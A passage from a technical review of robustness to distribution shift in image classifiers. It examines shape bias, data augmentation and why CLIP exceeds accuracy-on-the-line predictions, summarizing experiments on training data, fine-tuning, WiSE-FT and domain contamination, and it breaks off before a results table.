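Shape bias rises under nearly all of these methods, and accuracy on renditions often rises too. Gavrikov and Keuper used their 48 versions of ResNet-50 to test whether one causes the other. They used the same computer system and image preparation throughout, because they had found that some earlier studies compared scores obtained in incompatible ways. They calculated rank correlations, which show how closely the networks' order on one measure matches their order on another.

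Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on unfamiliar images rose and then fell as shape bias increased, and accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylized pictures peaked at a shape bias of about 50 percent. Among the other networks, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with average accuracy on those three sets and no significant correlation with accuracy on the other groups of tests. The moderate correlation calls for some caution because the average includes Stylized-ImageNet, where a network that ignores texture should do well almost by definition.

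Individual networks show how loose the connection is. These four score nearly the same on ImageNet-R:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe (torchvision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 41.6 |
| AugMix | 30 | 77.5 | 41.0 |
| Adversarial, limit 1 | 45 | 72.0 | 41.0 |
| Stylized copies only | 81 | 60.2 | 40.2 |

The networks with more shape bias are no more accurate on renditions than the others. They are further above the line because their ImageNet accuracy is lower, so effective robustness alone would make shape bias look very helpful.

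Networks with similar shape bias can also differ in effective robustness. Networks trained with NoisyMix, an augmentation method, and MoCo v3, a contrastive method, had shape biases of 32 and 33 percent, but their ImageNet-R accuracies were 45.8 and 37.1 percent. The difference in their ImageNet accuracies explains only about 4 points of that roughly 9-point gap.

The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix also doesn't fit the idea that robustness comes from giving up fine detail. When Gavrikov and Keuper filtered the fine detail out of photographs, it kept an average of 84 percent of its accuracy, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary network. When they filtered out the coarse structure instead, it kept 9 percent, compared with 1 percent. It had become better at using what was left in both cases. This may explain why its ImageNet accuracy hardly fell, since a network that learns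 additional cues doesn't need to discard texture.

These are still correlations between whole training recipes, which change many things besides shape bias. They are good evidence that shape bias is not enough to predict robustness, but they can't rule out that it contributes.

### Copying the development of human vision

A recent method gets a high shape bias without always losing accuracy on photographs. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) start training on images that imitate a newborn's poor eyesight, then improve the images until they match adult vision at age 25. Each pass through the training data corresponds to a certain number of months. At each age, the program uses curves based on measurements of human vision to blur the image, fade its colours and remove patterns whose contrast is too low.

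Lu and colleagues first tried many versions of the schedule on a set of 280,000 images, then used three of those versions to train ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Compared with ordinary training on ecoset, one version raised shape bias from 34 to 70 percent and accuracy from 63.0 to 65.0. Another reached a shape bias of 90 percent but lost some accuracy. The first result is an exception to the trade-off that Gavrikov and Keuper found on ImageNet. Ecoset's categories may partly explain it, because recognizing dogs requires less information about coats than separating 120 breeds does.

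The contrast step had the largest effect, raising shape bias to 73 percent by itself, while blur alone raised it to 41 percent. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the ages, so that the network saw the same mixture of image quality in random order.

In IllusionBench images, the parts of a scene are arranged to form a larger, hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the schedule identified the hidden shape in 36.2 percent of images, compared with 8.7 percent for the ordinary network and 14.3 percent for one trained on stylized images. Stylized training's high shape bias therefore did not carry over to hidden shapes. The schedule also helped with noise, blur and simulated bad weather. All these comparisons are with baselines and other models, and the main tests don't include ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. A high shape bias alone is not a good reason to expect the schedule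 to raise networks far above those lines.

### Which gains carry over

Xu and colleagues also used PACS, a small dataset with seven classes in four styles, which helps show how specific the gains are. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet in different ways, then trained each version further on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth.

| ImageNet training | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
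|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| Random convolutions, half the time | 84.5 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| Stylized | 85.3 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.8 |

Random convolutions raised the sketch score by 14 points but helped only slightly with paintings. Stylized training did better on paintings, as expected, since it borrows their brushwork. Neither method helped much with cartoons, which often exaggerate outlines as well as changing texture. The sketch score after ordinary training varied by several points between runs, too little to explain a 14-point gain.

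Hendrycks and colleagues tested several methods on shifts unrelated to artistic style. One set contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 misclassified. For the last column, they trained networks to identify types of business from North American storefronts and tested them on French ones.

| Training | ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-A | French storefronts |
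|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 41.3 | 2.2 | 43.3 |
| Stylized | 41.5 | 43.3 | 2.0 | 40.7 |
| AugMix | 41.1 | 45.6 | 3.8 | 44.6 |
| DeepAugment | 42.2 | 45.8 | 3.5 | 40.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8 | 48.3 | 3.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 41.3 | 45.7 | 6.1 | not tested |

Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix also helps on blurry photographs, where the resulting model beats the much larger ResNet-152. Together with the results on renditions and sketches, this is the best evidence that altering ImageNet's photographs can help with more than one kind of image. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as evidence against Taori and colleagues' earlier suggestion that such methods do little for naturally occurring shifts.

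But these images all differ from ordinary photographs in texture or fine detail, which the methods vary during training. On ImageNet-A, the combination does worse than simply using a larger network. On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, it scores 63.7 percent, which is what the line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. On the French storefronts, which differ in architecture and design, stylized training and DeepAugment both do worse than ordinary training.

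## How CLIP and other broadly trained models rise above the line

Training a ResNet-50 on altered ImageNet photographs raised it at most about 12 points above the ImageNet-R line without a large loss of accuracy on photographs. CLIP is more than 50 points above the line, although its designers used no special technique for renditions. The mixture of pictures in its training data is the best-supported explanation, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what CLIP is compared with.

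### CLIP and a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model in 2021, compares a large CLIP model with a ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 had trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, while CLIP classified zero-shot. Both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet. OpenAI gives these scores for the shifted test sets:

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
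|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The accuracy line predicts that CLIP and the ResNet-101 will be equally accurate on each shifted test set, so CLIP's lead can't come from classifying ImageNet photographs better. CLIP's odds of a right answer are 13 times the ResNet-101's on renditions, 4.5 times on sketches, and only 1.3 times on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The gap on ImageNet-A is exaggerated, because that set contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and the ResNet-101 is a similar model.

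At CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, the lines fitted earlier to 24 standard models predict about 35 percent on ImageNet-R and 24 percent on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore about 54 points on renditions and 37 on sketches. A standard model would need about 91 percent on ImageNet to match CLIP's sketch score and about 96 percent to match its rendition score. Wrong labels in the ImageNet test set make 96 percent unattainable.

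The 40-point gain on ObjectNet, which contains only photographs, suggests that familiarity with art doesn't explain all of CLIP's advantage. A small part of the gain comes from the class names. CLIP can use ObjectNet's names directly, whereas a network with a fixed list of classes needs its 1,000 ImageNet labels matched to them. Radford and colleagues found that using ObjectNet's names added 2.3 points.

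### The mixed record of earlier large datasets

Before CLIP, researchers had trained networks on far more data than ImageNet, with uneven results. Taori and colleagues tested 30 such models. The table shows how far some of them were from the ImageNetV2 line.

| Extra training data | Models | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| About a billion Instagram pictures | ResNeXts and ResNets | 1.0 to 1.7 |
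| YFCC, 100 million Flickr pictures and videos | ResNeXts and ResNets | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million pictures | EfficientNet-L2 | 1.1 |
| JFT | ResNet-101 | −0.2 |
| The larger ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes | Five BiT-M networks | −1.4 to −0.3 |
| 11,000 classes of the larger ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 2.1 |

Most of these gains are hardly larger than the scatter among standard models. GoogLeNet, for example, is 1.0 points above the line without any extra data. Results also differ between the two JFT models, even though their training pictures came from the same collection, and among the models trained on the larger ImageNet. Training on hundreds of times more pictures does not guarantee robustness.

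ImageNetV2 leaves little room for a gain, since even CLIP is less than 6 points ahead on it. On ImageNet-R, the best model trained on extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, but Taori and colleagues note that the benefit was again uneven.

They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter. To test variety, they trained networks on 125, 250 or 500 ImageNet classes and scored them all on the same 125. The number of classes changed accuracy but not effective robustness. However, all the classes came from ImageNet, so this test provides little evidence about the variety of pictures on the open web.

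### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of its training set, the distribution of training pictures, the use of language in training, the written prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

They rule out size because networks trained on larger or smaller random samples of one dataset stay on the same line. By itself, that is weak evidence about 400 million pictures, because the samples contained at most 1.28 million. Small CLIP models provide better evidence. OpenCLIP's developers report that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same effective robustness trend as OpenAI's models.

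#### Language in training

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues used ImageNet-Captions, their set of ImageNet photographs with the original Flickr text. The text is often indirect, like the title "A Phone Call at Night" for a payphone, but for 94 percent of the photographs the title, description or tags include the class name.

They trained CLIP's version of ResNet-50 on these photographs, either with captions and CLIP's contrastive method or with ordinary class labels. If language makes a network robust, a network trained on captions should do better on renditions than one trained on labels with the same ImageNet accuracy. The table is sorted by ImageNet accuracy.

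| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the photographs | 29.3 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Captions | 31.5 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| Labels, 40% of the photographs | 33.8 | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text network | 38.3 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| Labels, 60% of the photographs | 41.2 | 16.7 | 7.2 |
| Labels | 48.7 | 21.6 | 10.8 |
| "A photo of a …" with the class name | 50.5 | 17.4 | 7.5 |

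Caption training gave no advantage. Judging by the neighbouring rows, a label-trained network with 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet would score about 12 percent on renditions and 4 percent on sketches, slightly more than the caption-trained network did. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. Those models typically lost more than half their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

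Half a million captions may be too few to train a text network well, so Fang and colleagues replaced the untrained text network with the one from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and kept it fixed while the image network trained. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3 percent, but accuracy on renditions rose only about as much as it does for label-trained networks. This makes the shortage of captions a less likely explanation for the lack of extra robustness, but doesn't rule it out, because the image network was still trained only on ImageNet photographs with their short captions.

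Cleaner text did not improve robustness either. When the researchers replaced each caption with a sentence made from the class name, the network beat the label-trained one on ImageNet but did worse on renditions and sketches.

#### Prompts

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy depends on how the user words the class descriptions. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations on a trained CLIP model, using different class names, up to 80 sentence templates, and random words around the name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy so much.

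This can happen because the line is curved when plotted in percentage points. Suppose a standard model scores 80 percent on ImageNet and 29.5 percent on sketches, which puts it on the line fitted earlier. If it then answers half of all images at random, its scores fall to about 40 and 15 percent. The line predicts only about 4 percent on sketches for a model with 40 percent on ImageNet, so the model's effective robustness has risen by 11 points even though its accuracy fell on both datasets. Fang and colleagues found that poor prompts had much the same effect as mixing in random answers, so prompts don't explain why CLIP is robust.

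#### The contrastive loss

SimCLR and several related methods use a contrastive or similar loss without any text. Fang and colleagues examined networks trained on ImageNet with three of them (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) and found little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which aren't contrastive and learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, did somewhat better but were still far less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues don't explain the masked autoencoders' small advantage.

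#### The distribution of pictures

Only the training pictures themselves remain. Fang and colleagues had direct evidence for their importance from YFCC-15M, a subset of YFCC with 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP models trained on it are above the ImageNet line. The researchers tried to get the same result with almost no use of language:

1. They took a vision transformer that had trained on the YFCC pictures alone, using SimCLR.
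2. They searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one class.
3. They discarded the text and fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on those pictures, with the matched class as the label.

The labels were crude and covered 953 of the 1,000 classes, with a single picture in one class and 280,351 in another. Even so, the YFCC classifier scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model of the same design. A network with the same ImageNet accuracy trained on the labels of ImageNet-Captions would average about 14 percent across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. If the YFCC classifier's average covers the same four sets, it is 4 or 5 points higher than that of a comparable network trained on ImageNet photographs.

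Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers use varied pictures without paying anyone to label them. The comparison between captions and labels is convincing because both use the same pictures. But the gain from YFCC is a small fraction of CLIP's 51 points on renditions, and OpenAI has not released its training set, so no one can run the same experiment on the original model. The experiments also don't show which pictures in a web collection are responsible for the robustness.

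Later results suggest that the loss may matter after all. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP with SLIP, which adds SimCLR's loss to CLIP's. On ImageNet-R, SLIP models trained on YFCC-15M were on average 14.5 points above a line based on ImageNet accuracy, while CLIP models trained on the same data were 6.5 points above it. The SLIP results varied a lot between models. Shi and colleagues point out that SimCLR trains on altered pictures, which arguably changes the distribution as well as the loss. That would fit the earlier finding that distorting the colours of ImageNet photographs helps with sketches.

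### Differences between web sources

If the pictures matter most, collections from different parts of the web should produce different lines. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on six public sources, with 5 to 15 million pairs from each:

- YFCC, from Flickr
- LAION, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- Conceptual Captions, also from web pages
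- RedCaps, from 350 hand-picked sections of Reddit that mostly contain photographs
- Shutterstock, a seller of stock images
- WIT, from Wikipedia

On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same line. On the other sets, the height and slope of the line depended on the source. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. Wikipedia's careful curation gave it no general advantage.

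No source was best on every test, so robustness is not a single quality that a dataset has more or less of. Each source seems to help most with test images that resemble its own. A collection of everyday photographs from Reddit helps with everyday objects in odd positions, while a stock-image seller presumably offers many drawings. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't count the sketches in each source for this comparison, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

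#### Mixing sources

When Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the models' line fell between the lines for the two sources, so the models did not have the strengths of both. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but left the models on the same in-between line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

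Averaging the outputs of separately trained YFCC and LAION models with equal weight produced a combined model that fell on the same line as models trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. This also worked with all six sources, so a researcher could estimate how a new source would affect robustness without training a large model on the full mixture.

#### Why a mixture ends up in between

In the theorem by Miller and colleagues, the classifier's weights are unrelated to the shift, so the choice of training data can't affect the slope. Nguyen and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the training data, the ordinary test set and the shifted test set can each have a different class signal. These signals point in the directions $\theta$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the signal-to-noise ratios of the two test sets, the slope on probit axes approaches

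$$b = \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

as the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together.

Each cosine measures how closely the training signal matches the signal in a test set. The amount of training data and the noise added by the training method change both accuracies by the same factor, so they cancel out. More data of the same kind therefore moves a model along its line, while a different kind of data puts it on another line.

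Suppose that both test sets are equally noisy. Source A has a cosine of 0.9 with photographs and 0.3 with sketches, so its slope is $0.3/0.9 = 0.33$. Source B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 and a slope of 0.75. If the two sources have signals of equal strength and supply equal numbers of examples, the mixture's signal points along the average of the two directions. Its slope is

$$\frac{0.3+0.6}{0.9+0.8} = 0.53.$$

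At 95 percent accuracy on photographs, models trained on A, the mixture and B would score 70.8, 80.8 and 89.1 percent on sketches, respectively. When the cosines are positive, adding the numerators and denominators of two fractions in this way always gives a fraction between them, so a mixture can't beat its better source.

The model also applies to filtering. If researchers keep mainly the examples that an existing robust model scores highly, the slope of a network trained on them lies, on average, between that of the unfiltered data and that of the existing model. LAION's creators did something similar when they used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each picture matched its text and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. LAION is therefore not a fully independent check on CLIP.

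Like the two-cue model, this one has no offset and only two classes, so it can't reproduce the real sketch line. The filtering result also assumes slopes below 1, while the measured slopes on sketches are about 1 or higher. The model is better evidence for why mixing dilutes robustness than for how large the effect should be.

### A second reference test set

Effective robustness compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues argue that this is unfair when only some of the models were trained on ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on web pictures may classify web pictures very well but do less well on ImageNet's photographs and labels. The line then predicts too low an accuracy for it on other test sets, so the model appears robust.

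The robustness advantage of CLIP models over ImageNet models reverses when the reference test set comes from the CLIP models' training data instead of ImageNet. At equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP models trained on YFCC do better on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet. When models are instead matched by accuracy on a test set made from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly do better.

#### The two-reference formula

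Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on a test set made from the web data, the prediction is

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where expit converts a logit back into an accuracy, and a least-squares fit sets $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$. A model's effective robustness is then its shifted accuracy minus $\beta(x,y)$. On logit axes the line has become a plane.

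A model can be much more accurate than another on renditions without having higher effective robustness. In an invented example with $w_x = 0.2$, $w_y = 1$ and $b = -1$, two models both have 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The first scores 40 percent on the web test set, so the plane predicts 21.0 percent on renditions. The second scores 75 percent on the web test set, so the plane predicts 54.5 percent. If both models match these predictions, the second is 33.5 points better on renditions, but both have an effective robustness of zero.

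To make a web test set, the researchers searched the captions for ImageNet class names, as Fang and colleagues had done, and held out 50 pictures from each class that had enough. The LAION version has 20,400 pictures in 408 classes. For each shifted set, they then fitted one line and one plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on up to 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two.

| Shifted set | R² with ImageNet only | R² with both references | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet only | With both references |
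|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Shi and colleagues fitted the single-reference line to all the models, including those trained on LAION, which pull the line upwards. Models trained only on ImageNet are 9.5 points below the line on renditions, so the full gap between the two groups is about 19 points. The gap nearly disappears when both references are used.

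They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for both kinds of training data.

#### Is the second reference too much like the test?

The method assumes that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted set. LAION may not meet this assumption, because a random sample of web pictures with the word "lighthouse" in the caption can include paintings, logos and cartoons of lighthouses. Accuracy on the LAION test set would then partly measure how well a model recognizes renditions, and comparing models at equal LAION accuracy would hide differences in the skill that the researchers want to measure.

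A statistical concern supports the same conclusion. At a given ImageNet accuracy, models trained on LAION do better on LAION pictures than models trained on ImageNet. Any measurement that separates the two groups this well can account for a gap between them in the fit, whatever the gap's real cause. The models trained on mixtures provide a partial check. When Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit, the plane still predicted their accuracy on renditions with an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 when they were included. The plane therefore captures more than the difference between two separate groups.

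The YFCC results also support Shi and colleagues. Flickr mainly hosts photographs, so a test set made from YFCC probably contains fewer renditions than one made from LAION. Yet the second reference reduced the gap between YFCC and ImageNet models on ImageNet-R from about 6 points to 1.5. However, there was less to explain, because the original gap was much smaller than LAION's.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted sets may be more familiar to models trained on large web datasets. They and Fang both attribute CLIP's lead on renditions to its training data, but they disagree about whether to call that lead robustness. CLIP's higher accuracy matters to someone choosing a model to sort cartoons, but judging whether CLIP copes with unfamiliar styles requires knowing what was in its training data. A more direct test is to remove renditions from the web data before training.

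#### The points left for OpenCLIP

In larger models, some of the gain remains when a second reference is added. Shi and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs. On ImageNet-R, these models were 39.8 points above the single-reference line and 7.5 points above the two-reference plane. On sketches, they were 38.9 points above the line but 1.3 points below the plane.

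The 7.5 points could be a real benefit of training on more data. But the plane was fitted to models trained on at most 15 million LAION pairs, and the LAION models in the fit used ResNets, while OpenCLIP's models use vision transformers. Extending the plane to much stronger models of a different design could easily produce an error of a few points. The lack of any gain on sketches is another reason for caution, because a general ability to handle missing texture and colour should help there too.

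Shi's method can't settle the question for OpenAI's CLIP because it requires a test set drawn from the model's training data, which is private.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

CLIP's lead over standard models shrank when Radford and colleagues kept its image network fixed and fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labelled photographs.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | CLIP with a final layer fitted to ImageNet (%) | Change (points) |
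|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | −6.1 |

About 2 points of the ObjectNet loss come from no longer using ObjectNet's own class names. The rest of the table shows a large gain on photographs like ImageNet's and modest losses elsewhere.

Effective robustness falls much further than these losses suggest. On the lines used above, it drops from about 54 to 31 points on renditions and from 37 to 16 on sketches. The adapted model has a higher ImageNet accuracy, so the line expects more of it. For renditions, the prediction rises by over 18 points, while the model's actual accuracy falls by less than 5. Most of the lost robustness is therefore improvement on ImageNet that didn't carry over. (The calculation extends the lines slightly, since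 none of the 24 standard models reached 85.4 percent.)

This experiment changed only the weights that the final layer put on the image network's features, so the network can't have lost its ability to process sketches. Some of those features, such as typical backgrounds, predict ImageNet's labels but are less useful elsewhere. Radford and colleagues ask whether the gain on ImageNet comes mainly from such spurious patterns, but say they have no confident answer.

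Fitting a classifier to ImageNet can reduce its robustness even without raising its ImageNet accuracy. A final layer fitted to just 16 ImageNet photographs per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Even a little training on ImageNet seems to make the classifier rely more on cues specific to that dataset.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the network can specialize more. Fang and colleagues cite work by Anders Andreassen and others, who found that effective robustness falls almost continuously as fine-tuning proceeds. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that fine-tuned OpenCLIP models are less robust than the zero-shot versions but still clearly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet.

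#### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT, a method by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, tries to keep the accuracy gained by fine-tuning without losing so much robustness. It fine-tunes the network in the usual way, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

The result is a single network that runs as fast as either original. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one.

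The two-cue model suggests why averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers can be a good tradeoff. If the zero-shot classifier gives texture 44 percent of the weight that is best for photographs, and fine-tuning raises this to 100 percent, the average of the two gives texture 72 percent.

| Classifier | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy with uninformative texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 93.6 | 82.0 |
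| Average | 94.8 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 95.0 | 74.5 |

The averaged classifier keeps over four fifths of the improvement on photographs but only half of the loss under the shift. Accuracy on photographs is nearly flat around its best value, so the last adjustments towards that value add little accuracy on photographs but still reduce it under the shift. A deep network is not linear, so averaging two sets of weights could in principle ruin it. Averaging is more likely to work when the two sets are close together, as they tend to be when training for one started from the other.

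Shi and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT ($\alpha = 0.5$) on CLIP models they had trained on LAION. The table gives effective robustness in points.

| Model | ImageNet-R, ImageNet as reference | ImageNet-R, both references | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet as reference | ImageNet-Sketch, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on ImageNet | −9.5 | −0.5 | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Fine-tuned | −4.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
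| WiSE-FT | 13.1 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 10.2 |

With ImageNet as the only reference, the fine-tuned models are 5 points above the ImageNet-trained ones on renditions and 11 points above them on sketches. Averaging the weights increases these gaps to about 23 points on renditions and 24 on sketches.

WiSE-FT also stays well above the plane, unlike the zero-shot models trained on the same amount of LAION data. If the plane is a fair baseline, combining the two sets of weights has an effect that neither kind of training data explains. Shi and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because their method requires specifying a training distribution, and it is unclear what that is for an averaged network.

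## Whether CLIP generalizes to styles it has not seen

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's accuracy on renditions to its training pictures, but these came from the web and include several kinds that could be responsible. They may include the test images or near-copies of them, and they certainly include other drawings and paintings. They also include a much wider variety of photographs than ImageNet does, and a network might learn features from those photographs that work on drawings too. Only in this last case would a high score mean that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen.

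### What each explanation predicts

To separate these explanations, researchers can remove pictures from the training data, retrain the model and see how far its accuracy falls.

| Source of CLIP's accuracy on renditions | Effect of removing look-alikes of the test images | Effect of removing all renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of test images | Large drop | Large drop |
| Other pictures in the same style | Small drop | Large drop |
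| Features learned from varied photographs | Small drop | Small drop |

The second row describes domain contamination, in which the training data contain images in the same style as a supposedly unfamiliar test set, even if none duplicates a test image. All three explanations could be partly true, so the size of each drop matters.

### Removing look-alikes

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the first explanation on LAION-400M. That dataset contained near-duplicates (images that differ from a test image only by a small shift or crop) for 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04 percent for ImageNet's training set. Memorizing these near-duplicates could therefore add at most about 3 points to a model's sketch accuracy.

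A picture can also resemble a test image closely without being a copy. To measure this, the researchers compared the pictures' CLIP encodings, written $e(x)$. The similarity of a test image $t$ to a training set $D$ is then the cosine between $t$ and its closest match:

$$s(t,D) = \max_{x\in D}\cos\big(e(t),e(x)\big).$$

CLIP classified 35 percent of sketches correctly when the closest LAION picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69 percent when LAION contained a duplicate. This is only a correlation, and unusual drawings may have few look-alikes and also be hard to recognize.

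The researchers therefore removed LAION pictures that closely resembled the test sketches and retrained CLIP on the rest. They used ImageNet to set the similarity cutoff for each sketch. Suppose a test sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set. They would then delete every LAION picture with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6, probably including many pencil drawings of lighthouses. After they did this for every test sketch, no remaining LAION picture was more similar to a sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet picture.

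The starting dataset combined ImageNet's training photographs with LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with repeated and very similar pictures removed. The table gives the accuracy of a small CLIP model trained on each version of this dataset.

| Look-alikes removed | Pictures removed (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
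| Of ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Of six test sets together | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with 68.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet would score about 14 percent on sketches. CLIP scored about 36 points higher than that before they removed look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch images from its training data, and about 31 points higher afterwards. The look-alikes therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's lead.

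The researchers' rule deleted drawings of dogs that resembled a test drawing of a dog, but it kept drawings of other animals and objects, so they did not claim that the retrained CLIP had never seen a sketch. Removing a whole style would require a program that recognizes the style, and they weren't sure how such a program should treat tattoos or a small sketch on an object in a photograph.

### Sorting web pictures by texture

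A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), built such a program. One annotator first labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. A picture with fine-grained texture counted as natural, even if it was a high-quality computer rendering, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back was ambiguous. When two other annotators relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, the majority vote matched the original label for 93 percent.

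The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and chose the best one for finding natural images and the best one for finding renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98 percent of the pictures they accepted from a validation set were correct. At this setting, the classifiers missed more than half of the natural images and almost two thirds of the renditions. LAION-200M is so large that the accepted pictures still made training sets of 57 million pictures (LAION-Natural) and 16 million (LAION-Rendition).

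By this strict standard, at least 7.9 percent of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training set. With the classifiers' ordinary settings, the figures are 13.9 and 1.2 percent.

The classifiers also showed that at least 6.4 percent of the data left after pruning for all six test sets, or about 12 million pictures, were renditions. That is roughly three quarters of the clear renditions in LAION-200M. The pruning study had therefore removed images similar to test images but left most of the domain contamination in place.

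### Training without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on mixtures of the same size in which renditions replaced some of the natural images. They tested the models on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The rendition sets were ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and simple doodles called Quickdraw.

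The table gives average accuracy. For the cleaned sets, the researchers used their classifiers to keep only test pictures that clearly belonged to the intended type.

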